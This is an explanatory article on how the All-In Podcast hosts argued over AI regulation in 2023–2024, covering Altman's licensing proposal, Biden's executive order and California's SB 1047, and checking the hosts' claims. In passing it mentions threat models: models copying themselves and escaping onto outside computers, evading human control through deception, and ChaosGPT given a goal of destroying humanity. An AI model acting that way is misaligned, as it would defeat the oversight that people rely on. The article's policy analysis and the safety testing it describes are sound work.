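# The All-In Podcast's arguments against AI regulation, 2023–2024

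## The podcast, its hosts and the three proposals they argued over

The All-In Podcast is a weekly talk show about technology, business and politics. Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg, four friends who invest in technology companies, started it in March 2020. Calacanis usually moderates. AI became a regular subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and from April 2023 the hosts repeatedly discussed whether the government should regulate it.

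Three proposals dominated the American debate in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI models. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill imposing safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The hosts and their stakes

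Palihapitiya was an early Facebook executive who left in 2011 and founded the investment firm Social Capital. He had the most direct AI holding of the four hosts through Social Capital's early investment in Groq, which designs chips for running language models. Groq's cloud service ran open models, which anyone can download and run, so limits on those models would have reduced what Groq could sell. In 2024 Palihapitiya also launched 8090, a company that uses AI to write business software.

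Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer and then founded Yammer, a workplace social network that Microsoft bought in 2012 for $1.2 billion. In 2023 and 2024 he was a partner at Craft Ventures, a firm he co-founded that mostly funds business software startups. In May 2024 he launched Glue, a workplace chat product with a built-in AI assistant.

Calacanis published blogs before he became known as an angel investor for his early investment in Uber. His firm, LAUNCH, runs an accelerator and buys small stakes in many very young companies. A rule that raised the cost of starting a software company would have directly affected his portfolio.

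Friedberg was the host furthest from the software business, and he used AI in biology more than he sold it. He founded The Climate Corporation, a farm data and insurance company that Monsanto bought in 2013, and went on to run The Production Board, which starts and funds companies in food, farming and the life sciences. In late 2023 he became chief executive of one of them, the plant-breeding company Ohalo.

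None of the four hosts ran a laboratory that trained the largest models. They had invested mostly in smaller companies that would build on such models, run them or compete with their makers, so they had a financial reason to dislike any rule that favoured the biggest developers.

### Altman's licensing agency

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman gave three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He would form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He would write safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by independent experts.

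Licensing here means that a developer needs a government body's permission before building or releasing certain AI models. Of the three proposals, only Altman's called for it. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a weaker requirement, since it would only oblige a company to make itself known. At the hearing he dropped the registration option. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether these tools should need a licence, Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for it. Public coverage, such as Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*, also described a licensing agency.

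Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest test would be a compute threshold, which would apply the law to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. He warned that the number would have to change as algorithms improved, and said he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do, though it would be harder to write. Asked for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He wanted smaller companies, independent researchers and open models left out of the strict rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, and that he had in mind future systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks).

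Two objections that the podcast hosts would press were first raised at the hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, Altman said it could slow American industry until China or someone else pulled ahead, and could place burdens on smaller firms that only a company like OpenAI could handle. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the second risk regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Marcus described a version in which the government appears to act, little changes, and the paperwork keeps small players out, but he still supported an agency.

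The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, was less enthusiastic about Altman's proposed agency. She asked Congress to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress did not create the agency in 2023 or 2024.

### The executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register, and most of it instructs federal agencies to do things such as write guidelines, speed up visas, study the labour market and enforce civil rights law. The compulsory duties for AI developers are in section 4.2 and depend on a definition.

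A "dual-use foundation model" is a model that

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could with easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order's examples of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards meant to block these uses.

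The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to develop one. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour and flaws. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

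Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies. To require the reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct and question private industry for national defence. The choice drew criticism, but the duty was to disclose information, and nothing in section 4.2 required companies to get approval before training or releasing a model.

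The order called for advice that could have led to stricter rules. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing the training, publication and use of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Within 270 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to consult the public on open models and report on their benefits and risks, with recommendations for policy and regulation. The order did not restrict the release of open models in the meantime.

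The order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for its rules on cloud companies. Commerce was to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The default threshold was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size described above. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities, keeping records of names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. These requirements concerned only foreign customers, so they did not cover an American startup renting servers at home.

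The order gave Commerce 240 days to report on methods for labelling AI-generated content, for example by watermarking (embedding a mark that is hard to remove), and for detecting it and tracing its origin. Guidance on those tools would follow, and then the White House budget office would tell federal agencies how to label and authenticate their own material. The order did not require private companies to label anything.

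The order also had a section on competition, which instructed agencies to use their powers to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals and directed some support to small businesses. It is hard to say how much this would have achieved, because the order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 by Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Another order that month directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). One of the three was the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post Sacks had taken by then.

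### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047. The California Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and both houses approved the final text at the end of August 2024. That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order, but also required that the computing cost more than $100 million at average market prices.

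The bill applied only if both conditions held. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, so developers who spent less would have stayed exempt however large their models became. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar amount would have changed only with inflation.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

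The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other similarly serious harms counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

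Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact information such as trade secrets. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies the developer controlled, so it did not require Meta, for example, to switch off copies of an open model on other people's machines.

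Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, submit an annual statement of compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer, American or foreign, who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

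No official had to approve the model at any stage. The developer made the judgement, and the state could challenge it in court.

Enforcement fell to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages and for court orders to stop a violation. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected employees who told the state about dangers.

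Wiener amended the bill in August after criticism from the industry and suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and gave some of its functions to an existing agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, the usual standard in American injury law. The August amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for a member of the open-source community, would approve changes to the thresholds. TechRepublic's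 *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes the board as the Division's replacement.

The amendments also removed criminal penalties for perjury, which were the basis for a popular claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified even before the amendments.

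The final text of California's AI safety bill allows penalties for an imminent threat as well as for harm already done. Press accounts overstated how much the amendments narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened.

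Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's threshold, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

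In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that the state might have to act without the federal government. He also objected that SB 1047 overlooked small models. A law that met this objection would cover the startups SB 1047 had spared.

### The episodes and their transcripts

The hosts took up these proposals in five main episodes.

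| Date | Episode | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | E124 | A month before the Senate hearing |
| 19 May 2023 | E129 | Three days after the hearing |
| 3 November 2023 | E152 | Four days after Biden signed the executive order |
| 10 May 2024 | Interview with Sam Altman | While SB 1047 was before the legislature |
| December 2024 | Episode with Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box | After the SB 1047 veto and Trump's election |

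The available transcripts of these episodes were made by software that didn't reliably mark who was speaking, so in some passages the only clue is how the others address the speaker. If Calacanis calls on "Sacks" and a new speaker replies, the reply is probably Sacks's, but a quick exchange among all four can be impossible to attribute without the recording. Words may also be misheard. Even Hendrix's rush transcript of the Senate hearing, which names its speakers, has "Philanthropic" instead of Anthropic where Senator Cory Booker worries about the Google-backed AI company.

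## The hosts' debate over licensing AI models in 2023

Palihapitiya called for an agency to approve AI models a month before Altman did. None of his co-hosts agreed, and the hosts argued about it for 35 minutes in episode 124 of *All-In*.

The argument began with AutoGPT, a free program that was about two weeks old. A user gives it a goal, and it prompts a language model repeatedly, adding to its own list of tasks. A friend of Sacks used it to plan a family wine-tasting trip, and it found a venue with a lawn for the children and drew up a schedule and a budget. Someone else had made ChaosGPT, a version given the goal of destroying humanity. Sacks considered it a joke, but Palihapitiya saw it as a warning of what a single malicious person might soon be able to do.

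### Palihapitiya's proposed agency

Palihapitiya had made his case earlier that week in a Twitter post that Calacanis read out on the show. He wrote that companies need government approval for new drugs, new kinds of aircraft and securities, so AI would need an overseer too. Securities are a poor comparison because the Securities and Exchange Commission checks what a company discloses, not whether the investment is good.

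His preferred model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. He liked that it hires specialists and has several routes to approval, some taking days in an emergency and others years. An AI agency could vary its scrutiny in the same way. He also said the FDA lets people make any drug they want and steps in when they want to sell it. In fact it steps in earlier, because a company must submit its plans before it first tests a drug on people, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial.

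Palihapitiya thought the government would inevitably regulate AI, and would do it badly without a new agency. Without one, he expected Congress to pass a "brittle" law or officials to stretch an old one, leaving the Supreme Court to decide what it meant. His example was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote it before modern social media existed and has never agreed on a replacement. At the time of the episode, the Supreme Court was considering whether Section 230 protected YouTube when it recommended terrorist videos. The Court decided that case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, in May 2023 without answering the question.

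The example supports his complaint that Congress is slow to update technology law. It is a weaker argument for an agency, because Congress would have to write the law creating it, and companies could still challenge the agency's decisions in court.

Palihapitiya wanted the government to enforce approval through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He had run Facebook's developer platform, where, he said, staff ran outside developers' code in a sandbox (a closed test environment) before letting it go live. Apple and Google review phone apps in a similar way. The cloud companies would have to do the same for AI, using tests developed by the new agency's experts. People could still run what they liked on their own machines.

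Friedberg asked what the agency would oversee. Palihapitiya's answers shifted between the model, the code and the agent. AutoGPT was a program that sent requests to OpenAI's models, and ChaosGPT was much the same program with a different goal typed in. An agency that approved the model and the program would have approved nearly everything ChaosGPT needed. Catching it would have required monitoring users' requests while the system was running, which is a security team's job and has little in common with approving a drug.

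### Whether anyone could test a model

Sacks said it was too early to regulate AI, though he did not rule out regulating it later. He thought his co-hosts were treating AI as more powerful than it was. He wanted to see how people misused the tools and what safeguards the companies developed before anyone created a regulatory agency.

Sacks's main practical objection was that AI had no agreed test, whereas drug regulators have the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. AutoGPT had been harmless when his friend used it, and Sacks asked how a reviewer should rule on a program that was fine in 99.9 percent of cases but that someone might conceivably misuse. He expected an agency facing that question to slow development drastically.

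Palihapitiya replied that drug approval is less standardised than Sacks made it sound, since each company negotiates with the FDA over what to measure and how. He predicted that if DeepMind and OpenAI both had to agree that a model was safe, their researchers would find a systematic way to test it. He also suggested running agents in closed-off copies of the internet, which he thought could show within weeks whether an agent was good or bad.

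Some tests of this kind already existed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. But Sacks was right that there was no agreed standard for which tests a model should have to pass.

Waiting to regulate AI would not necessarily have produced an agreed test for models. Controlled trials became routine for new drugs partly because Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to show through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. An AI agency might have forced developers to agree on tests in the same way, though until then it would have had to make decisions using poor ones.

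The speed of AI progress worried all the hosts. One of them, probably Palihapitiya, estimated that with new tools appearing every two or three days, six months in AI would bring as much change as ten to twelve years in other technologies. Sacks agreed that "we are on a bullet train to something". He saw this as another reason to hold off on regulation, because a new agency would not understand what it was regulating.

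### The cost to small developers

Sacks credited 25 years of progress in software to "permissionless innovation", his term for building and releasing products without prior government approval. It allowed a university dropout, he said, to turn a project into a company. If founders needed Washington's approval first, big donors and the politically connected would get it, and the next Mark Zuckerberg, working in a dorm room, would not know how to compete. He pointed to the drug industry, where a new company has to raise hundreds of millions of dollars and two people in a garage have no chance.

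Palihapitiya answered that drug trials are expensive because companies must test on hundreds or thousands of people of different ages, sexes and races. He said testing software in a sandbox would be much simpler and cheaper. He accepted that approval might mean "a little bit more friction for some of these mom and pops", but thought the worst outcomes, such as an AI agent bringing down a plane, were bad enough to justify slowing some people down.

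Sacks's two objections, about expense and politics, were stronger in combination. Cheaper tests would have dealt with the expense, but without an agreed standard, officials would still have had to use their own judgement, which would have given an advantage to companies that knew them.

Palihapitiya's plan would also have burdened the kind of company he hoped to fund. Earlier in the episode, he had talked about backing hundreds of one-person teams that would use AI agents to undercut large software firms. His plan would have required those teams to get approval before running their agents in the cloud, while the large firms could have hired people to deal with the agency.

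### Friedberg's case for outcome-based regulation

Friedberg wanted the law to ban harmful acts and results, whatever tool people use, and not to regulate the writing of software. It is already illegal to break into a computer or steal personal information. He said people can forge letters in Microsoft Word and fake financial statements in Excel, and the law punishes the fraud without restricting the programs. He did not object to public bodies enforcing such laws, and he thought rules on selling AI products were at least feasible.

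Palihapitiya asked what law would deal with ChaosGPT. He imagined someone with no technical skill telling an agent to exploit an unknown flaw in Windows, hack into a plane and bring it down. He worried that agents would let anyone carry out attacks that few people had the skills for in 2023. American law already makes every step of such an attack a crime, so outcome-based regulation would let the government punish the attacker. It would do less to prevent the attack, especially when the attacker is abroad or does not expect to be caught.

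Friedberg thought that controlling the models would not prevent it either. He said that GPT-4 took up only a few terabytes by some estimates, so someone could store it on a hard drive and run it on servers anywhere. A criminal, he said, would not use Amazon's cloud. Palihapitiya replied that American networks could block traffic from countries whose oversight they did not trust, such as Tajikistan. Friedberg thought this confirmed the problem, because enforcing such a system would require monitoring and firewalls across the open internet.

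GPT-4 was a poor example, because OpenAI kept its weights private, so outsiders could not simply copy them. The argument fits open models better. In March 2023, weeks before the episode, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers, and no regulator could have recalled all the copies.

Friedberg had a strong case against trying to control copies of published models, but it does not rule out licensing the largest training runs. A regulator can act before a developer publishes a model. Training the most capable models took large clusters of specialised chips, which few companies could afford and which are hard to hide.

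Calacanis defended Palihapitiya's idea with a comparison to cars. You can build a car without brakes and drive it on your own land, but it has to meet the standards of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration before you take it on the road. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal standards, and the agency can test cars and order recalls, but it does not approve them before they go on sale. The comparison therefore supports binding safety standards, but not the advance approval that Palihapitiya wanted.

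Friedberg also warned that development would move abroad. The world has more than 180 countries, he said, and they had struggled to coordinate even on climate change and finance. Palihapitiya replied that they would not need to coordinate. The United States, Europe, Canada, Japan and China each have their own drug regulator, and their rules overlap a good deal.

That is a fair answer to part of the objection. A foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans, and a licensing law could likewise cover any company that offered a model in the United States, wherever it was based. But a free download would be harder to keep out than a shipment of pills. Developers abroad could also improve their products in other markets while American companies waited for approval, the competitive loss that Friedberg and Sacks both feared.

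### Calacanis and self-regulation

Calacanis agreed with Palihapitiya that AI tools were already dangerous, and he was most worried about fraud. He said an agent could build huge numbers of fake bank websites, email the banks' customers, learn which messages fooled people and empty their accounts. During the recording he found a new post from a developer whose AI agent had built and published a website with user logins, and he argued that a phishing site needed the same thing. He thought criminals could increase identity theft and fraud tenfold. Sacks said he was "postulating capabilities that don't yet exist", and that one working website was a long way from an attack on the whole banking system.

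Calacanis nevertheless wanted the industry to regulate itself, partly to keep the government from imposing heavier rules. He cited the film industry, which runs its own ratings system. Sacks also wanted to rely on the companies, and the two bickered over who had suggested it first. Sacks said that "trust and safety" had often been a euphemism for censorship, but he thought it appropriate for companies like OpenAI to limit how people could use their tools.

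Self-regulation has the same gap Friedberg saw in licensing. OpenAI can refuse to help with phishing and close a criminal's account, but it has no power over someone running an open model on a private server. Self-regulation also depends on companies maintaining safeguards that lose them money or customers, and Calacanis did not say what should happen if they stopped.

Sacks expected the police to use AI too, and he cited Bitcoin as a precedent. People once dismissed it as money for criminals, he said, until the company Chainalysis learned to trace transactions and helped investigators bring prosecutions. The comparison is a little optimistic, because Bitcoin records every transaction on a public ledger, while a model running on someone's own computer need not leave any public record. Tracing can also be slow. The hosts laughed about James Zhong, who exploited a bug in the online drug market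 Silk Road in 2012 to withdraw more bitcoin than he had put in. Federal agents found the money in 2021.

### Altman's licence and regulatory capture

The hosts returned to licensing in E129, just after Altman had proposed it to the Senate. Sacks now directed his criticism at Altman's company. "Sam just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture," he said, according to *E129* (2023), an unofficial digest of the show by All-In Podcast Summary. Palihapitiya still favoured careful oversight. *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* shows that Gary Marcus, like Palihapitiya, used the FDA as a model, asking for "a safety-review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment".

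Sacks's suspicion was reasonable, and Altman had acknowledged at the hearing that an agency could favour OpenAI over smaller firms. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had also said that the company stopped sharing its models openly more because of competition than safety (Fortune, 2023).

Altman asked Congress to spare smaller companies and open models, which is evidence against Sacks's reading. But he added that they would still have to "comply with things", a phrase vague enough to leave room for that reading. Even a sincere proposal can protect the company that makes it, so the effect of a licence would have depended more on its terms than on Altman's motives.

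The accusation of regulatory capture outlasted the licensing proposal. The investor Bill Gurley gave a talk on regulatory capture at the hosts' conference in September 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Altman was warning Congress against rules that would slow down American AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026, by then about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

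The hosts also discussed whether open models had made licensing unworkable. The show notes for All-In's *E129* (2023) link to a public ranking of open models and to MPT-7B, a model that the startup MosaicML had released two weeks earlier. MosaicML said it cost about $200,000 to train. According to Summify's *E129*, a machine-generated summary, the hosts compared auditing such models to auditing Linux upgrades. Linux is a free operating system that programmers around the world keep changing.

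Friedberg said there was no good way to track and approve models in 2023, and he thought the problem would be worse in five or ten years, "once these models all move on to the edge of the network" (quoted in All-In Predictions, *E129*, 2025). By "the edge" he meant people's own devices, where anyone could run and modify a model without a cloud company knowing.

This argument is in some tension with Sacks's, because a licence that no one can enforce cannot protect OpenAI from competitors. They can both be right only if the licence can be enforced against some developers and not others. A startup with American customers and investors would have to obey the law, while a criminal or an anonymous programmer could ignore it. Licensing would then burden OpenAI's legitimate rivals and do little for safety.

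How many rivals a licensing rule burdened would depend on its compute threshold. MPT-7B has about 7 billion parameters, and MosaicML trained it on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 4 × 10^22 operations. Altman did not give the Senate a number, but the threshold in Biden's executive order five months later was roughly 2,500 times higher. A rule with that threshold would have exempted MPT-7B and the student founder in Sacks's example. Palihapitiya's plan had no such exemption, so Sacks's argument about dorm-room startups was much stronger against that plan than against Altman's.

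## What the hosts said about Biden's executive order and SB 1047

Four days after Biden signed the order, the hosts discussed it on *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI, Ukraine's "Cronkite Moment"* (2023) and mostly agreed. Palihapitiya had wanted an AI regulator since April, but he disliked the order almost as much as Sacks and Friedberg did. Calacanis was away that week, and nobody defended the order.

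### Friedberg's objection

Friedberg opened by calling the fear that AI would destroy the world "largely fear porn". His main complaint, as in April, was that officials were regulating "systems and methods" instead of outcomes. He now made this complaint about the EU as well as the US government.

Friedberg read out the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and said that none of it described a loss or an application. He was right that a company would have to report before anyone had done any harm. But the definition also requires a model to be good at dangerous tasks, and he stopped reading just before the examples, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Those examples are the kind of outcome he wanted the law to address.

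Friedberg also thought the order would soon be out of date. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came out in 2017, and he said the industry was still "in the first inning". He predicted that within three years the order's standards would look like "medieval literature". If the federal government dictated how Americans could build models, he expected India, China and Singapore to get well ahead.

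Biden's order partly allowed for the pace of change. According to the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce was to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, so the compute threshold was only a starting point. But Commerce could not rewrite the definition Friedberg read out, with its "tens of billions of parameters", because it was part of the order itself.

### Four claims about the order

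Friedberg said the order "largely demands voluntary action" from companies, which would submit their models, infrastructure and tools for review. He was wrong about the section that mattered most to developers, which required companies training the largest models to report test results and security details, though not to hand over the models. Most other companies had no new duties, even voluntary ones. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

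Friedberg may have been thinking of July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. His description would better suit Executive Order 14409, from June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that this order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not establish formal licensing.

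Palihapitiya thought that companies had to "self report" once a model reached a certain number of parameters, and he asked why that number was important. He was partly right. Parameter count was part of the order's definition of the models it covered, but the initial trigger for reporting was a compute threshold. For example, the largest version of Llama 2, the open model Meta had released that July, has 70 billion parameters, enough to meet the size condition. But Meta trained it on two trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/120 of the threshold. Friedberg said the government was deciding "the size that the model can be", but the order did not limit the size of any model.

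Friedberg was also wrong to say that every piece of AI content would need a watermark, since only federal agencies were due to receive labelling instructions. He called a watermark requirement an outrageous infringement of the First Amendment, but none applied to artists or film studios.

Friedberg did ask a good question, though, about whether Photoshop, Pixar films and singers who use Auto-Tune would count as AI content. The executive order, as published in the Federal Register, defines "synthetic content" as information "significantly modified or generated by algorithms, including by AI". A Pixar film would easily fit that definition, and a heavily retouched photograph might too. A compulsory labelling law that used the same definition would have had the problem he described.

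The most serious claim was that the order gave agencies authority "to go into private servers and run audits", which Friedberg said would give the government access to private computing infrastructure for the first time. The order contained no such power. The Defense Production Act does allow the president to inspect a company's records and premises, but Congress granted that power in the 1950s, and Biden used the Act in the order only to ask for reports.

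The hosts made several smaller claims about the order, and one of them was right.

| Claim on the show | Verdict | What the order provided |
|---|---|---|
| A chief AI officer in every agency would regulate private companies' systems (Friedberg) | Wrong | These officers managed their own agency's use of AI |
| Biden directed the Federal Trade Commission and required the Federal Communications Commission to act (Sacks) | Overstated | Biden encouraged both agencies, which are independent, to consider acting |
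| Models had to account for diversity, equity and inclusion (probably Sacks) | Wrong | Agencies had to guard against discrimination in areas such as housing and public benefits, but developers had no such duty |
| Cloud companies would have to report foreigners who used their services | Partly right | Commerce was to propose a rule covering foreigners who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity |
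| Immigration would become easier for AI specialists | Right | Agencies had to speed up and simplify their visas |

The hosts joked most about the foreign-customer rule. One compared the paperwork to a "TPS report", the pointless form in the film *Office Space*, and another asked what would happen to a foreigner working at Facebook on an H-1B visa. The rule would not have affected that worker, because it concerned the cloud company's customer, which would be the employer. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, placed these requirements under an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

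### Sacks on pre-crime and a federal software commission

Sacks said Biden's executive order had convicted AI of a "pre crime", a phrase from *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. He meant that Biden had listed a "parade of horribles" and used it to justify guiding a technology that had not caused them.

Sacks took his main example from a blog post by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Sinofsky cited books from the early years of personal computing, such as *The Rise of the Computer State*, that predicted the end of privacy. Sacks said that no president responded with an order to guide the microprocessor, and the industry flourished. If one had, he argued, IBM would gladly have helped write the rules, and the result would have been extreme regulatory capture.

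Sacks was right that Americans could build and sell computers without asking permission, but the government did act on the dangers. Congress limited what federal agencies could do with personal records in the Privacy Act of 1974, and during the Cold War the government restricted exports of computers above set performance levels. The industry grew with those rules in place. The executive order's reporting requirement was also mild, since a company that filed its reports could go on training and selling its model.

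Sacks believed that lobbyists for large technology companies had shaped the order to "keep out new entrants". He said their main target was open-source software, and that a company like OpenAI would want to "pull up the ladder" before open models gained momentum. *Variety* had reported that Biden grew more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. Sacks suspected that the White House was spreading this anecdote to hide the lobbying, but he gave no evidence for it.

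The large companies did have access to the administration, and Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023. But the order would be an odd result of a campaign against new entrants, because its reporting duty fell on the biggest developers and it left open models unrestricted. In July 2024, the Commerce Department reported on open models and advised against restricting them for the time being.

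Sacks was more persuasive about what might come next. He expected the many agencies named in the order to write thousands of pages of overlapping rules. Companies would be unable to keep up and would "cry uncle", begging for a single agency to deal with. Because every technology company was adding AI to its products, he argued, an AI agency would in practice be a "federal software commission". Founders would then need permission from Washington, as drug and telecom companies do. A co-host asked whether the government had caused the confusion on purpose. Sacks doubted it was that deliberate and attributed it to politicians who believed in central planning or wanted campaign contributions.

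For Sacks's prediction to come true, the agencies would have had to write binding rules, but most of their instructions were to produce reports and guidelines or to manage their own use of AI. The new agency would also have had to cover everyone who used AI. Sacks was right that the line between AI and other software was disappearing in ordinary products, but it was still easy to distinguish training a very large model from adding a chatbot to a payroll program, and a compute threshold did so. His prediction therefore depended on a later government lowering or dropping the threshold.

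Sacks drew on a talk that Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark, gave at the hosts' conference that September. Gurley called the talk "2,851 Miles", after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington, and argued that this distance explained much of the Valley's success. He built on the economist George Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. One of his examples was Tropos, a company he had backed that made equipment for citywide Wi-Fi. With Verizon's support, Pennsylvania passed a law that restricted cities from offering such networks.

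In Gurley's example of regulatory capture, an established company backed a law that kept its competitors out of the market. Sacks did not identify a similar provision in Biden's order.

### Palihapitiya's narrower regulator

Palihapitiya called the order "a little bit of a kitchen sink". He said it had begun in the Senate with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, whom he had met, and had grown incoherent as more important people added their ideas. He seems to have confused the order, which Biden's staff wrote, with the legislation Schumer was holding meetings to prepare.

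He still thought the Food and Drug Administration was the best model, but he now wanted to regulate much less. In April he had proposed that cloud companies test AI programs before running them. In November he said that "most of this stuff is just software" and that only some very specific kinds of businesses should have to test their products in a sandbox before selling them. He did not define these businesses, though he thought it would be easy to do so.

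He also mentioned an essay in which he had listed the arguments against his own plan. In the automatic transcript, *Real estate chaos, WeWork bankruptcy, Biden regulates AI*, he says that, unfortunately, every one of them "is not valid". He probably said "now valid", since he immediately complained about the government's handling of the matter. If so, he was conceding that the order had proved his critics right about what regulators would do.

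### Altman's answers in May 2024

Six months later the hosts put their objections to Altman. On the episode *In conversation with Sam Altman*, Palihapitiya asked what people meant by regulating AI, and Friedberg asked about California's proposals. Altman said that most of the proposals he had seen concerned him and that he feared each state would make its own rules. OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047 that August.

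He wanted an international agency to ensure reasonable safety testing of the most powerful systems, and he compared it to the oversight of nuclear weapons. The agency would look for abilities such as designing a biological weapon or self-improvement without human help. He did not think GPT-4 posed a material threat of that kind, but he expected that later systems could, and sooner than "decades and decades from now".

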